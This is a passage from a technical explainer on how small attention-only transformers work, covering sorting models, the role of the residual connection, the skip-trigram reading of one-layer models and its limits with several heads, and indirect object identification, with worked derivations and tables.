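The formula has no term for the current token. In [2, 7, 4], the last position holds a 4, but the correct output there is 7. Because the input is in random order, the digit at a position is little help in predicting which digit belongs there. If the direct path raised some logits based on the current token, it would mostly add errors.

A head without the residual connection can compute the formula exactly. It gives every digit a score of 0, the start token a score of $\ln(k+0.5)$, and the end and padding tokens very low scores. The query then depends only on the position. As in the first sorting model, the vectors are long enough for any tables this requires.

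The trained model may still use the part of the direct path that comes from the position embeddings. Qi and Zhong's digit curves match $\min(0, a - x)$ only up to scaling, a shift and an added multiple of $x$. If every curve contains an extra $\beta x$, a list of $n$ digits adds $n\beta x$, so the peak moves as the list gets longer. The attention weights sum to one, so adding $-\beta x$ to the logits has the same effect as adding it to every column of the OV table. That cancels the extra slope for lists of any length and changes only the slope that the start token must supply. The position vectors could add this term through the direct path, and so could a bias in the unembedding. Qi and Zhong don't report whether either does, and they didn't run the model without the direct path.

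### Duplicates and the constant query

Qi and Zhong's remaining model, like the first, outputs the sorted list after a separator, but its ten digits can repeat. The rule "find the next larger number" therefore fails, because the correct next number may be another copy of the current one.

Training on uniformly random digits gave poor results on lists with many duplicates, so for all the lists with duplicates, two thirds of the training examples were made harder by drawing their numbers from a random subset of the digits. The model then sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of lists from the harder mixture. Its average loss was 0.015, compared with 0.0003 for the model that sorts in place. In one error, it wrote seven 8s for a list with six. In another, it wrote an 8 in place of the first 9 for a list of five 1s and five 9s. Limiting how much any single prediction could count in training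 raised accuracy to 99.5% on random lists and 97.1% on the harder mixture.

This was surprising, because the causal model has the easier task. All its lists have the same length, and it can also read the numbers it has already written. Qi and Zhong suggest that training leaves it partway between the two algorithms. Its attention is fairly even among the digits 0 to 4, as in the formula, but among 5 to 9 it is stronger on numbers larger than the current one. The second pattern appears early in training, and the model only partly replaces it later. The model that sorts in place can't use the numbers already written, so it has only the formula to learn.

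They tested this idea by giving the causal model a constant query that ignores the current token. The loss fell to about 0.0003 and the accuracy rose to 100%. Removing this information from the attention scores improved the model, so the original architecture could represent a better solution, but training did not reach it.

The test also raises a question about the residual connection. In Qi and Zhong's code, the same learned vector replaces the query at *every* position, so neither the token nor the position can affect the query. By the rule at the start of this section, only two things can then make the outputs differ from one position to the next:

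- The mask lets each later position see one more written number. If the head attends to those numbers, each of them can add another multiple of $x$ to the logits.
- The residual connection adds the current token's vector and its position vector. If the head ignores the numbers already written, its output is the same at every position, and the position vector on the direct path has to supply the whole term in $k$.

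Either would work for lists of a fixed length. In the second case, the model would fail completely without the direct path, writing the same number ten times. Qi and Zhong found that the digits have the same kind of curves as before and that the separator now plays a similar role to the start token. These findings don't settle which case applies, but setting the direct path to zero in this model would.

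### Where researchers have measured the direct path

Gross and colleagues measured the direct path in their 151 one-head models, which output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The path's entries are about 2.5 in size, whereas in the OV table, a number's entry for itself is on average 21.7 higher than its entry for another number. They conclude that the direct path contributes negligibly to performance. They also found that replacing the path's entries for each current token with an average over all current tokens hardly changed the lower bound on accuracy that they could prove. The path's small contribution to each output is therefore much the same whatever the current token is.

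The positions of the attended numbers matter just as little in these models. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

The direct path could still determine the output in a few close cases. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by 3.4. In the list [49, 49, 49, 50], the 50 gets 53% of the weight and the three 49s share 47%. If the OV entries are typical, the logit for 50 is only about 1.5 higher than the logit for 49, which is less than the size of an entry in the direct path. Lists with this many numbers so close to the maximum are rare, so they hardly affect the average.

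Gatmiry and colleagues ran a related removal test on two-layer models. The second attention layer normally receives the sum of the token embedding, the first attention layer's output and the first MLP's output. When they replaced this sum with the MLP's output alone, sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05 percentage points in the 13 models they analysed, so the second layer didn't need to receive the token's embedding through the residual connection. But the test doesn't show what a one-layer model would lose, because the MLP's input already included that embedding and the final prediction still received it unchanged.

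In preliminary experiments with positional embeddings, they also found that each token attended to itself and that the models were not accurate without this. The heads of the language model Zhai examined had a similar tendency.

### The last even number

In the two-number model that Mahajne and Moldwin trained to output the latest even number after a "+", the residual connection appears to play the larger part in determining the output. The vocabulary has 12 tokens, "+" and the numbers from 0 to 10, and the model takes up to eight tokens as input. There are therefore only 96 possible input vectors, and a single plot can show all of them.

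Training arranged these vectors to suit the task. The even numbers are well separated, the odd numbers form a tight cluster, and "+" is far from both. The position vectors rise in steps, so each token appears as eight points in a rising line. When "+" is the current token, its attention scores are higher for even numbers than for odd ones, and higher for later positions than for earlier ones. The head's output is therefore almost identical to the latest even number's value vector.

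The point for "+" starts where the model confidently predicts some even number, and the head moves it into the zone of the correct one. These zones fill the lower half of the plane. Attention leaves the points for the numbers in the upper half, where many next tokens are plausible and "+" is the most likely. The residual connection therefore supplies the type of answer and the head the particular number.

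The model seems to have learned these two parts in the same order. The error rate after "+" stayed near 90% for about the first 7,500 of 20,000 steps, although the overall loss was already falling. During those steps, the model was learning how common each token is and how to tell "+" from the numbers. It learned to retrieve the right number only afterwards.

The residual connection matters more here than in the sorting models because this model predicts at every position, whereas the sorting models' predictions count only after they have read the whole list. If a text begins with 4, the head can attend only to that 4 at the first position, so without the residual connection its output is the value vector of 4. The correct prediction there is 30% for "+" and about 6% for each number. If the next token is "+" and the head attends almost entirely to the 4, as it does in the trained model, its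 output is almost the same vector, but the correct prediction is now 4 with certainty.

A model without the residual connection would therefore have to keep a substantial share of its attention on the "+", so that both the operator and the number can be recovered from the mixture. This is the conflict described earlier between carrying the current token and reading the others. An MLP might be able to decode such a mixture, but vectors of only two numbers leave little room for this.

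Mahajne and Moldwin did not train or test a model without the residual connection. Their plot of the input vectors on the output plane shows what the model would predict if the head contributed nothing. They also plot the value vectors on the same plane, which corresponds to removing the connection and giving one token all the attention. They report that the value vectors lie in the same order as the zones for the even numbers, but this doesn't establish that each vector lies inside the right zone. The analysis covers only one task and one random seed.

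## Whether a model with few heads can be read from its weights

Research on the sorting models found an algorithm in the weights and then checked it against the outputs. Elhage and colleagues claim more generally that any one-layer attention-only model is a bigram table plus tables of skip-trigrams, and that we can read these tables from the weights without running the model. The main objection is that attention weights must sum to one, so the effect of one token depends on which others are present. This matters less with one head, because the model's top prediction still comes from a sum with one term per visible token, which is not generally true with two heads.

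### The skip-trigram claim

A head raises the logit of C after "A … B" if B has a high QK score for A and A's column of the OV table has a high entry for C. Elhage and colleagues write that we can "simply read off skip-trigrams from the joint OV and QK matrices".

The evidence comes from small language models, most of them with 12 heads of width 64. Many of the largest table entries correspond to recognisable patterns. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Some patterns depend on how the model splits text into tokens. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one, so some heads attend from "R" back to the one-token version and raise the logit of "alph".

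Most heads mainly copy. To measure this, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of each OV table. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant extent. The measure isn't conclusive, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head's contribution to "A … B C" is the attention weight that B gives to A, multiplied by A's OV entry for C. Because the attention weight doesn't depend on C and the OV entry doesn't depend on B, a head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models' heads, though they didn't measure how much these reduced accuracy.

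The residual connection can repair much of this damage. Suppose "keep" raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" by 5 each. The direct path's bigram table then determines which of the two is more likely. If it puts "mind" 4 above "bay" after "in" and 4 below it after "at", the right word is about 55 times as likely as the wrong one in both phrases. "Keep" still makes "bay" more likely after "in" relative to other words, but this does no harm if the bigram table gives "bay" a low enough score there. Without the residual connection, the head would have to attend partly to "in" or "at" to distinguish the two phrases.

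### How attention weights compete

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a note that an attention weight depends on every token the head can see. For one head without position information, *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) gives the same weights as the sampling formula of Ildiz and colleagues. A token's weight is its frequency times the exponential of its score, divided by a normaliser that has a term for every token present.

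If a token with a score of 2 appears among ten tokens with a score of 0, it gets 42% of the attention. Adding one token with a score of 5 reduces that share to about 4%. The first token's effect on every logit shrinks almost tenfold, although its table entries haven't changed.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that this competition makes the claim mathematically false. In a sum of skip-trigrams, each earlier token has a fixed effect for a given current token, but in a softmax head that effect also depends on the other tokens in the context. Shlegeris also argued that we can't tell what a score does without knowing the scores it competes with and how often the tokens occur together.

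With a single head, though, competition can't change the order of the outputs in the way this might suggest. Let $w_j = e^{s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the current token's score for position $j$, and let $Z$ be the sum of all the $w_j$. Write $B(t_i, C)$ for the bigram table's entry for output $C$ after the current token, and $V(t_j, C)$ for the OV table's entry for $C$ and an attended token. Multiplying the logit of $C$ by $Z$ gives

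$$Z \cdot \text{logit}_i(C) = \sum_{j \le i} w_j\,\big[B(t_i, C) + V(t_j, C)\big].$$

$Z$ is positive and the same for every $C$, so the output with the highest sum also has the highest logit. Each term in the sum depends only on the current token, one attended token and $C$, so it has the form of a skip-trigram. With position embeddings, the terms also depend on position, but each still involves only one attended token.

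A one-head model therefore has exactly the same top prediction as a sum of skip-trigrams, though the strengths of those skip-trigrams aren't simply the OV entries. Without the residual connection, the same formula holds with $B$ removed. The model's probabilities differ from those given by the sum, because they depend on the gaps between logits, which depend on $Z$.

With two heads, we have to multiply by two normalisers, so each head's terms get multiplied by the other head's normaliser. This produces a term for every pair of visible tokens. A combination of two earlier tokens can therefore determine the model's top output, even if neither token is informative alone.

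### Four strings that no sum of skip-trigrams can handle

Shlegeris constructed a task of this kind. A model reads three characters and must predict the fourth, and only four strings are possible: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The answer is T after AC or BD, and F after AD or BC. Either of the first two characters alone leaves T and F equally likely, and the third character is always Q.

To prove that no sum of skip-trigrams works, let $f$ be the first character's contribution to T's lead over F, let $g$ be the second character's contribution, and let $q$ be everything that comes from Q. The four strings require

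$$q + f(A) + g(C) > 0, \qquad q + f(B) + g(D) > 0,$$
$$q + f(A) + g(D) < 0, \qquad q + f(B) + g(C) < 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top row gives $2q + f(A) + f(B) + g(C) + g(D) > 0$. Adding the two in the bottom row shows that the same sum is less than zero, which is a contradiction. So no number of skip-trigrams can do the task, even if their effects depend on position. The residual connection doesn't help, because the direct path is already part of $q$. The proof also rules out every model with a single attention head, by the formula above.

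Two heads can solve it. Shlegeris's scores are 100,000 in size, but 10 is enough:

| Attended token | Head 1: score | Head 1: raises | Head 2: score | Head 2: raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

If the string starts with B, head 1 gives B almost all its attention and writes almost nothing. If it starts with A, head 1 attends to C or D and raises the correct answer. Head 2 does the same job for strings that start with B:

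| Input | Head 1 attends to | Head 2 attends to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | C, raising T | A | T |
| A D Q | D, raising F | A | F |
| B C Q | B | C, raising F | F |
| B D Q | B | D, raising T | T |

Head 1's table contains the skip-trigram "C … Q T", but this pattern has almost no effect when B is present. If the head attends to C, B is absent, so attention to one token carries information about another. This model doesn't need a residual connection either. Shlegeris expected training to find a solution like this easily but didn't report training a model on the task.

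### What the two sides agree on

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the framework paper, accepted the example and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared them to proteins that bind to the same target. A table of binding affinities correctly describes each protein, but a protein with a high affinity can block one with a lower affinity. To predict what happens in a mixture, we need both the table and a list of what the mixture contains.

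Olah also thought that the paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" might have caused confusion. It meant that the heads are independent of each other, because each adds its own output to the sum, not that the skip-trigrams within a head are independent. Olah had known that skip-trigrams within a head compete for attention but hadn't realised that this competition could produce behaviour like that in the four-string task.

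So the remaining dispute is over what counts as understanding a model, not over the mathematics. Elhage and colleagues compare reading a one-layer model to reading the weights of a giant linear regression, where each coefficient has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. The comparison is nearly exact for the top prediction of a one-head model. It fails for the four-string model because head 1's score of 0 for C can be interpreted only relative to B's score of 10.

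Shlegeris doubts that we can understand models without considering their data, and gives a hypothetical example. A head might suggest related nouns in news articles, but in source code attend to Python keywords and write nothing. Its table would contain noun patterns that also occur in source code, and someone who read only those entries wouldn't learn that they have no effect when the head attends to the keywords.

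Olah is more worried about the opposite mistake, which is to rely on an explanation that holds only for familiar text. Such an explanation may fail in the unusual situations that matter most for safety. Similarly, a list of the proteins that block each other in practice is shorter than a full table of affinities, but it can fail when a new mixture appears. These concerns are compatible. The model's full tables are the better basis for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar text, provided the prediction includes the normaliser, but data are needed to find out which entries matter on familiar text.

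### Naming the person who isn't repeated

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models to identify indirect objects. The original task uses sentences in which one of two people, such as John and Mary, gives something to the other, and each sentence stops before naming the recipient. If John is the giver, the next word should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Adhikari reduced the task to three names between a start token and an end token. The answer is John after "John Mary Mary" and Mary after "John Mary John". Six possible names give 60 prompts. The models had vectors of eight numbers and a residual connection, but no MLP or layer normalization.

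| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| No attention layer | 16.7% probability for each of the six names |
| One layer, one head | About 50% for each of the two names in the prompt |
| One layer, two heads | 100% accuracy |
| One layer, two heads, no position embeddings | About 70% accuracy |

Every training batch contained all 60 prompts, so the results show what the models could learn but not whether they would generalise to new names. The two-head model had no more parameters than the one-head model because each of its heads was half as wide.

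**Why one head fails.** In the trained head's OV table, each name raises its own logit and slightly lowers the others, so the head copies names. Suppose every name copies itself equally strongly and nothing else in the model favours one name over another. The head must then copy, because otherwise the two names in the prompt couldn't get higher logits than the four absent names. Of the two names present, the one that gets more attention has the higher logit.

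The end token's score for each name is the sum of a part for the name and a part for its position. After exponentiation, the attention weight is proportional to $\alpha_{\text{token}} \cdot p_{\text{position}}$. Call the names A and B. The two kinds of prompt require

$$\text{A B B} \to \text{A}: \quad \alpha_A\, p_1 > \alpha_B\,(p_2 + p_3),$$
$$\text{A B A} \to \text{B}: \quad \alpha_B\, p_2 > \alpha_A\,(p_1 + p_3).$$

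All these numbers are positive, so the first line implies $\alpha_A p_1 > \alpha_B p_2$ and the second implies the reverse, which means they can't both hold. If the head ignores the third name and attends equally to the other two, those two names tie, which matches the 50% that Adhikari found. The residual connection can't break the tie, because the current token is the same end token at the same position in every prompt, so the direct path always adds the same numbers to the logits.

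Treating names differently doesn't help if position affects only the queries and keys. A's lead over B is A's output score minus B's, and C is a third name. Changing the last name of "A B A" from A to B must increase this lead, while changing the first name of "A C C" from A to B must decrease it. But in the sum for one head, each name contributes a single term to the lead, and its position only multiplies that term by a positive number. Replacing A with B therefore changes the lead in the same direction at both positions, so no OV table or direct path can solve the task.

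**How one head could succeed.** In Adhikari's models, position embeddings also enter the value vectors, and this makes a one-head solution possible. Number the names from 1 to 6, and let each name's weight before normalisation equal its number. Let the value vector hold +1 at the first two positions and −1 at the third, whatever the name. Apart from the normaliser, the head's output is then

$$n_1 + n_2 - n_3,$$

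which is the number of the unrepeated name. For the names 2, 5, 5 it is 2, and for 2, 5, 2 it is 5.

The unembedding can turn this number into the right prediction. Give the start token a weight of 1 and a value of 1 in a separate coordinate. If name $m$ has the unembedding entries $m$ and $-m^2/2$ for the two coordinates, its logit is proportional to

$$(n_1 + n_2 - n_3)\,m - \tfrac12 m^2,$$

which is highest when $m$ is the number of the unrepeated name. This fits within vectors of eight numbers, and multiplying the values by a few hundred makes the predictions confident. The head uses attention weights as a code for the names and doesn't copy anything.

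The construction shows that a single head can solve the task, with or without the residual connection, contrary to Adhikari's conclusion. The one-head model's 50% is therefore a result of training, not a limit on what the model can represent. Training may not have produced this code because it works only if several weights have nearly the right values at once, whereas copying is useful from the start of training.

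### What the two heads do

In the two-head model, Adhikari describes one head as additive and the other as contrastive. The additive head attends to the first two names by position, and its output points roughly in the direction of the correct name plus the incorrect one. The contrastive head's output points roughly in the direction of the correct name minus the incorrect one, so adding the two outputs mostly cancels the incorrect name. This is a simplification, since the contrastive head's output also has a component in the direction of the sum of the two names.

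In a simpler version that would also work, one head copies the first two names while the other attends to the third and lowers its logit. For "John Mary Mary", John gets +1 and Mary gets +1 − 1 = 0. Each name has a fixed effect at each position, so this is a sum of skip-trigrams with positions. The task is beyond only those skip-gram models that ignore position, though Adhikari presents it as beyond skip-gram models without that qualification. Unlike the four-string task, it doesn't require attention weights to compete. Two heads make the task easier mainly because one OV table can copy while the other subtracts.

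Adhikari also reports that the contrastive head attends to the last name and to whichever of the first two isn't repeated. This can't be literally true, because in a one-layer model the scores of the first two names depend only on those names and their positions. The ratio between their attention weights is therefore the same in "John Mary Mary" and "John Mary John", so the head can't switch its attention between the first two names.

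Adhikari's attention maps are averages over many pairs of names, and an average can shift even if the ratio between any two names' weights stays the same. Suppose position has no effect and one name has ten times the weight of the other before normalisation. Averaged over both ways of assigning the names, the unrepeated name gets 44% of the attention and each copy of the repeated name gets 28%. The head appears to favour the unrepeated name, even though the weight it gives a name before normalisation doesn't depend on whether that name is repeated.

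The same effect can explain the results without position embeddings, where both heads attended most to the correct name on average and the model gave it a probability of about 67%. In principle, the model can identify the correct name without positions, because it is always the one that occurs once. But if the heads treated all names alike, each name's score relative to the absent names would be proportional to how often it occurs. The repeated name would then score higher than the correct one if the heads copied, and the absent names would score higher than the correct one if the heads did the opposite. The model therefore reaches 70% accuracy only because it treats some names differently from others.

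### What the weights determine and what needs data

For any given prompt, the tables and the normaliser give the exact output of a one-layer attention-only model. Accuracy is different, because it is an average over prompts and depends on how often each one occurs. Gross and colleagues assumed that all lists of four numbers are equally likely when they proved lower bounds on the accuracy of their 151 one-head models. There are about 16.8 million such lists. The table gives the average bound for three methods:

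| Method | Accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use the QK table, OV table and direct path | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also simplify the tables and bound their parts separately | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second method works because one head's comparison of two outputs is a sum over tokens. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the sum for a list with largest number $m$, last number $q$ and two others, $x$ and $y$, is the average of the sums for the same list with $x$ twice and with $y$ twice. If the model is right about both of those lists, it must also be right about the list with $x$ and $y$. Gross and colleagues therefore only had to check lists with at most three different numbers.

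The third method loses accuracy because it assumes the worst about whatever it leaves out. It can, for example, pair an OV entry with the most harmful direct-path entry for any current number, even if the two never occur in the same list. The resulting errors add up quickly. The full QK table is very close to rank one, but when the researchers simplified each of the matrices that produce it, the worst-case errors made the guarantee worthless. Even with one head and a known algorithm, a short description of the weights guarantees much less accuracy than the model achieves.

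In language models, data are also needed to tell which table entries matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expands the 2.9 million parameters of a one-layer model with an MLP into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. The size of a connection was a poor guide to its importance. For the token "IN", the largest entry in the direct path favours the impossible continuation "utions", but it affected predictions only about a thousandth as much as the token's most effective entries. Establishing this required measuring effects on about 537 million tokens of text.

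Removing the 70% of connections measured to have the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But about half of the sampled connections helped predictions on average, so there may still be tens of millions to interpret.

One feature in that model shows why reading the direct path and attention separately can be misleading. The feature responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct connections come from positions, but attention contributes nearly opposite amounts, so the two together add little more than a constant. Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar input through attention. The direct path distinguishes them by lowering the feature's input much more for other whitespace than for line breaks, so whether the feature is active depends on the information about the current token that the residual connection carries.

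Individual weights are harder to interpret than table entries, because a table entry in a one-layer model connects two known tokens, while a single weight may contribute to many entries. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model to describe when removing a given weight changes predictions, and tested each description on new text. In transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, 12% to 31% of weights had a short description that passed the test. The share was lower in ordinary dense transformers.

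The best evidence on how common competition is comes from a deeper model, GPT-2 small. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) broke each head's output into features, which are directions active in only a few contexts, and looked for rules that predict when a feature is active. One rule from the first layer is an earlier "If" followed by a current "then". Each input vector in that layer corresponds to a known token, so the rules resemble the skip-trigrams of a one-layer model.

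About 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well. The test somewhat favoured the rules, because they only had to separate a feature's strongest activations from cases where it was inactive. Rules chosen using a small amount of training text identified more of the active cases than rules chosen from the weights alone, and fewer were needed, but they also produced more false alarms.

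Friedman and colleagues also looked for distractors, which are inputs that attract more attention than the input in a rule and reduce the feature's activation. More than a quarter of the first-layer features had a rule with a distractor. The researchers found further signs of competition between inputs, since features tended to be less active when a distractor was present and a few depended on which of two inputs occurred more often. But only a small share of the examples that matched a rule also contained its distractor. The weights show that many rules allow competition, but how often it happens depends on the text.
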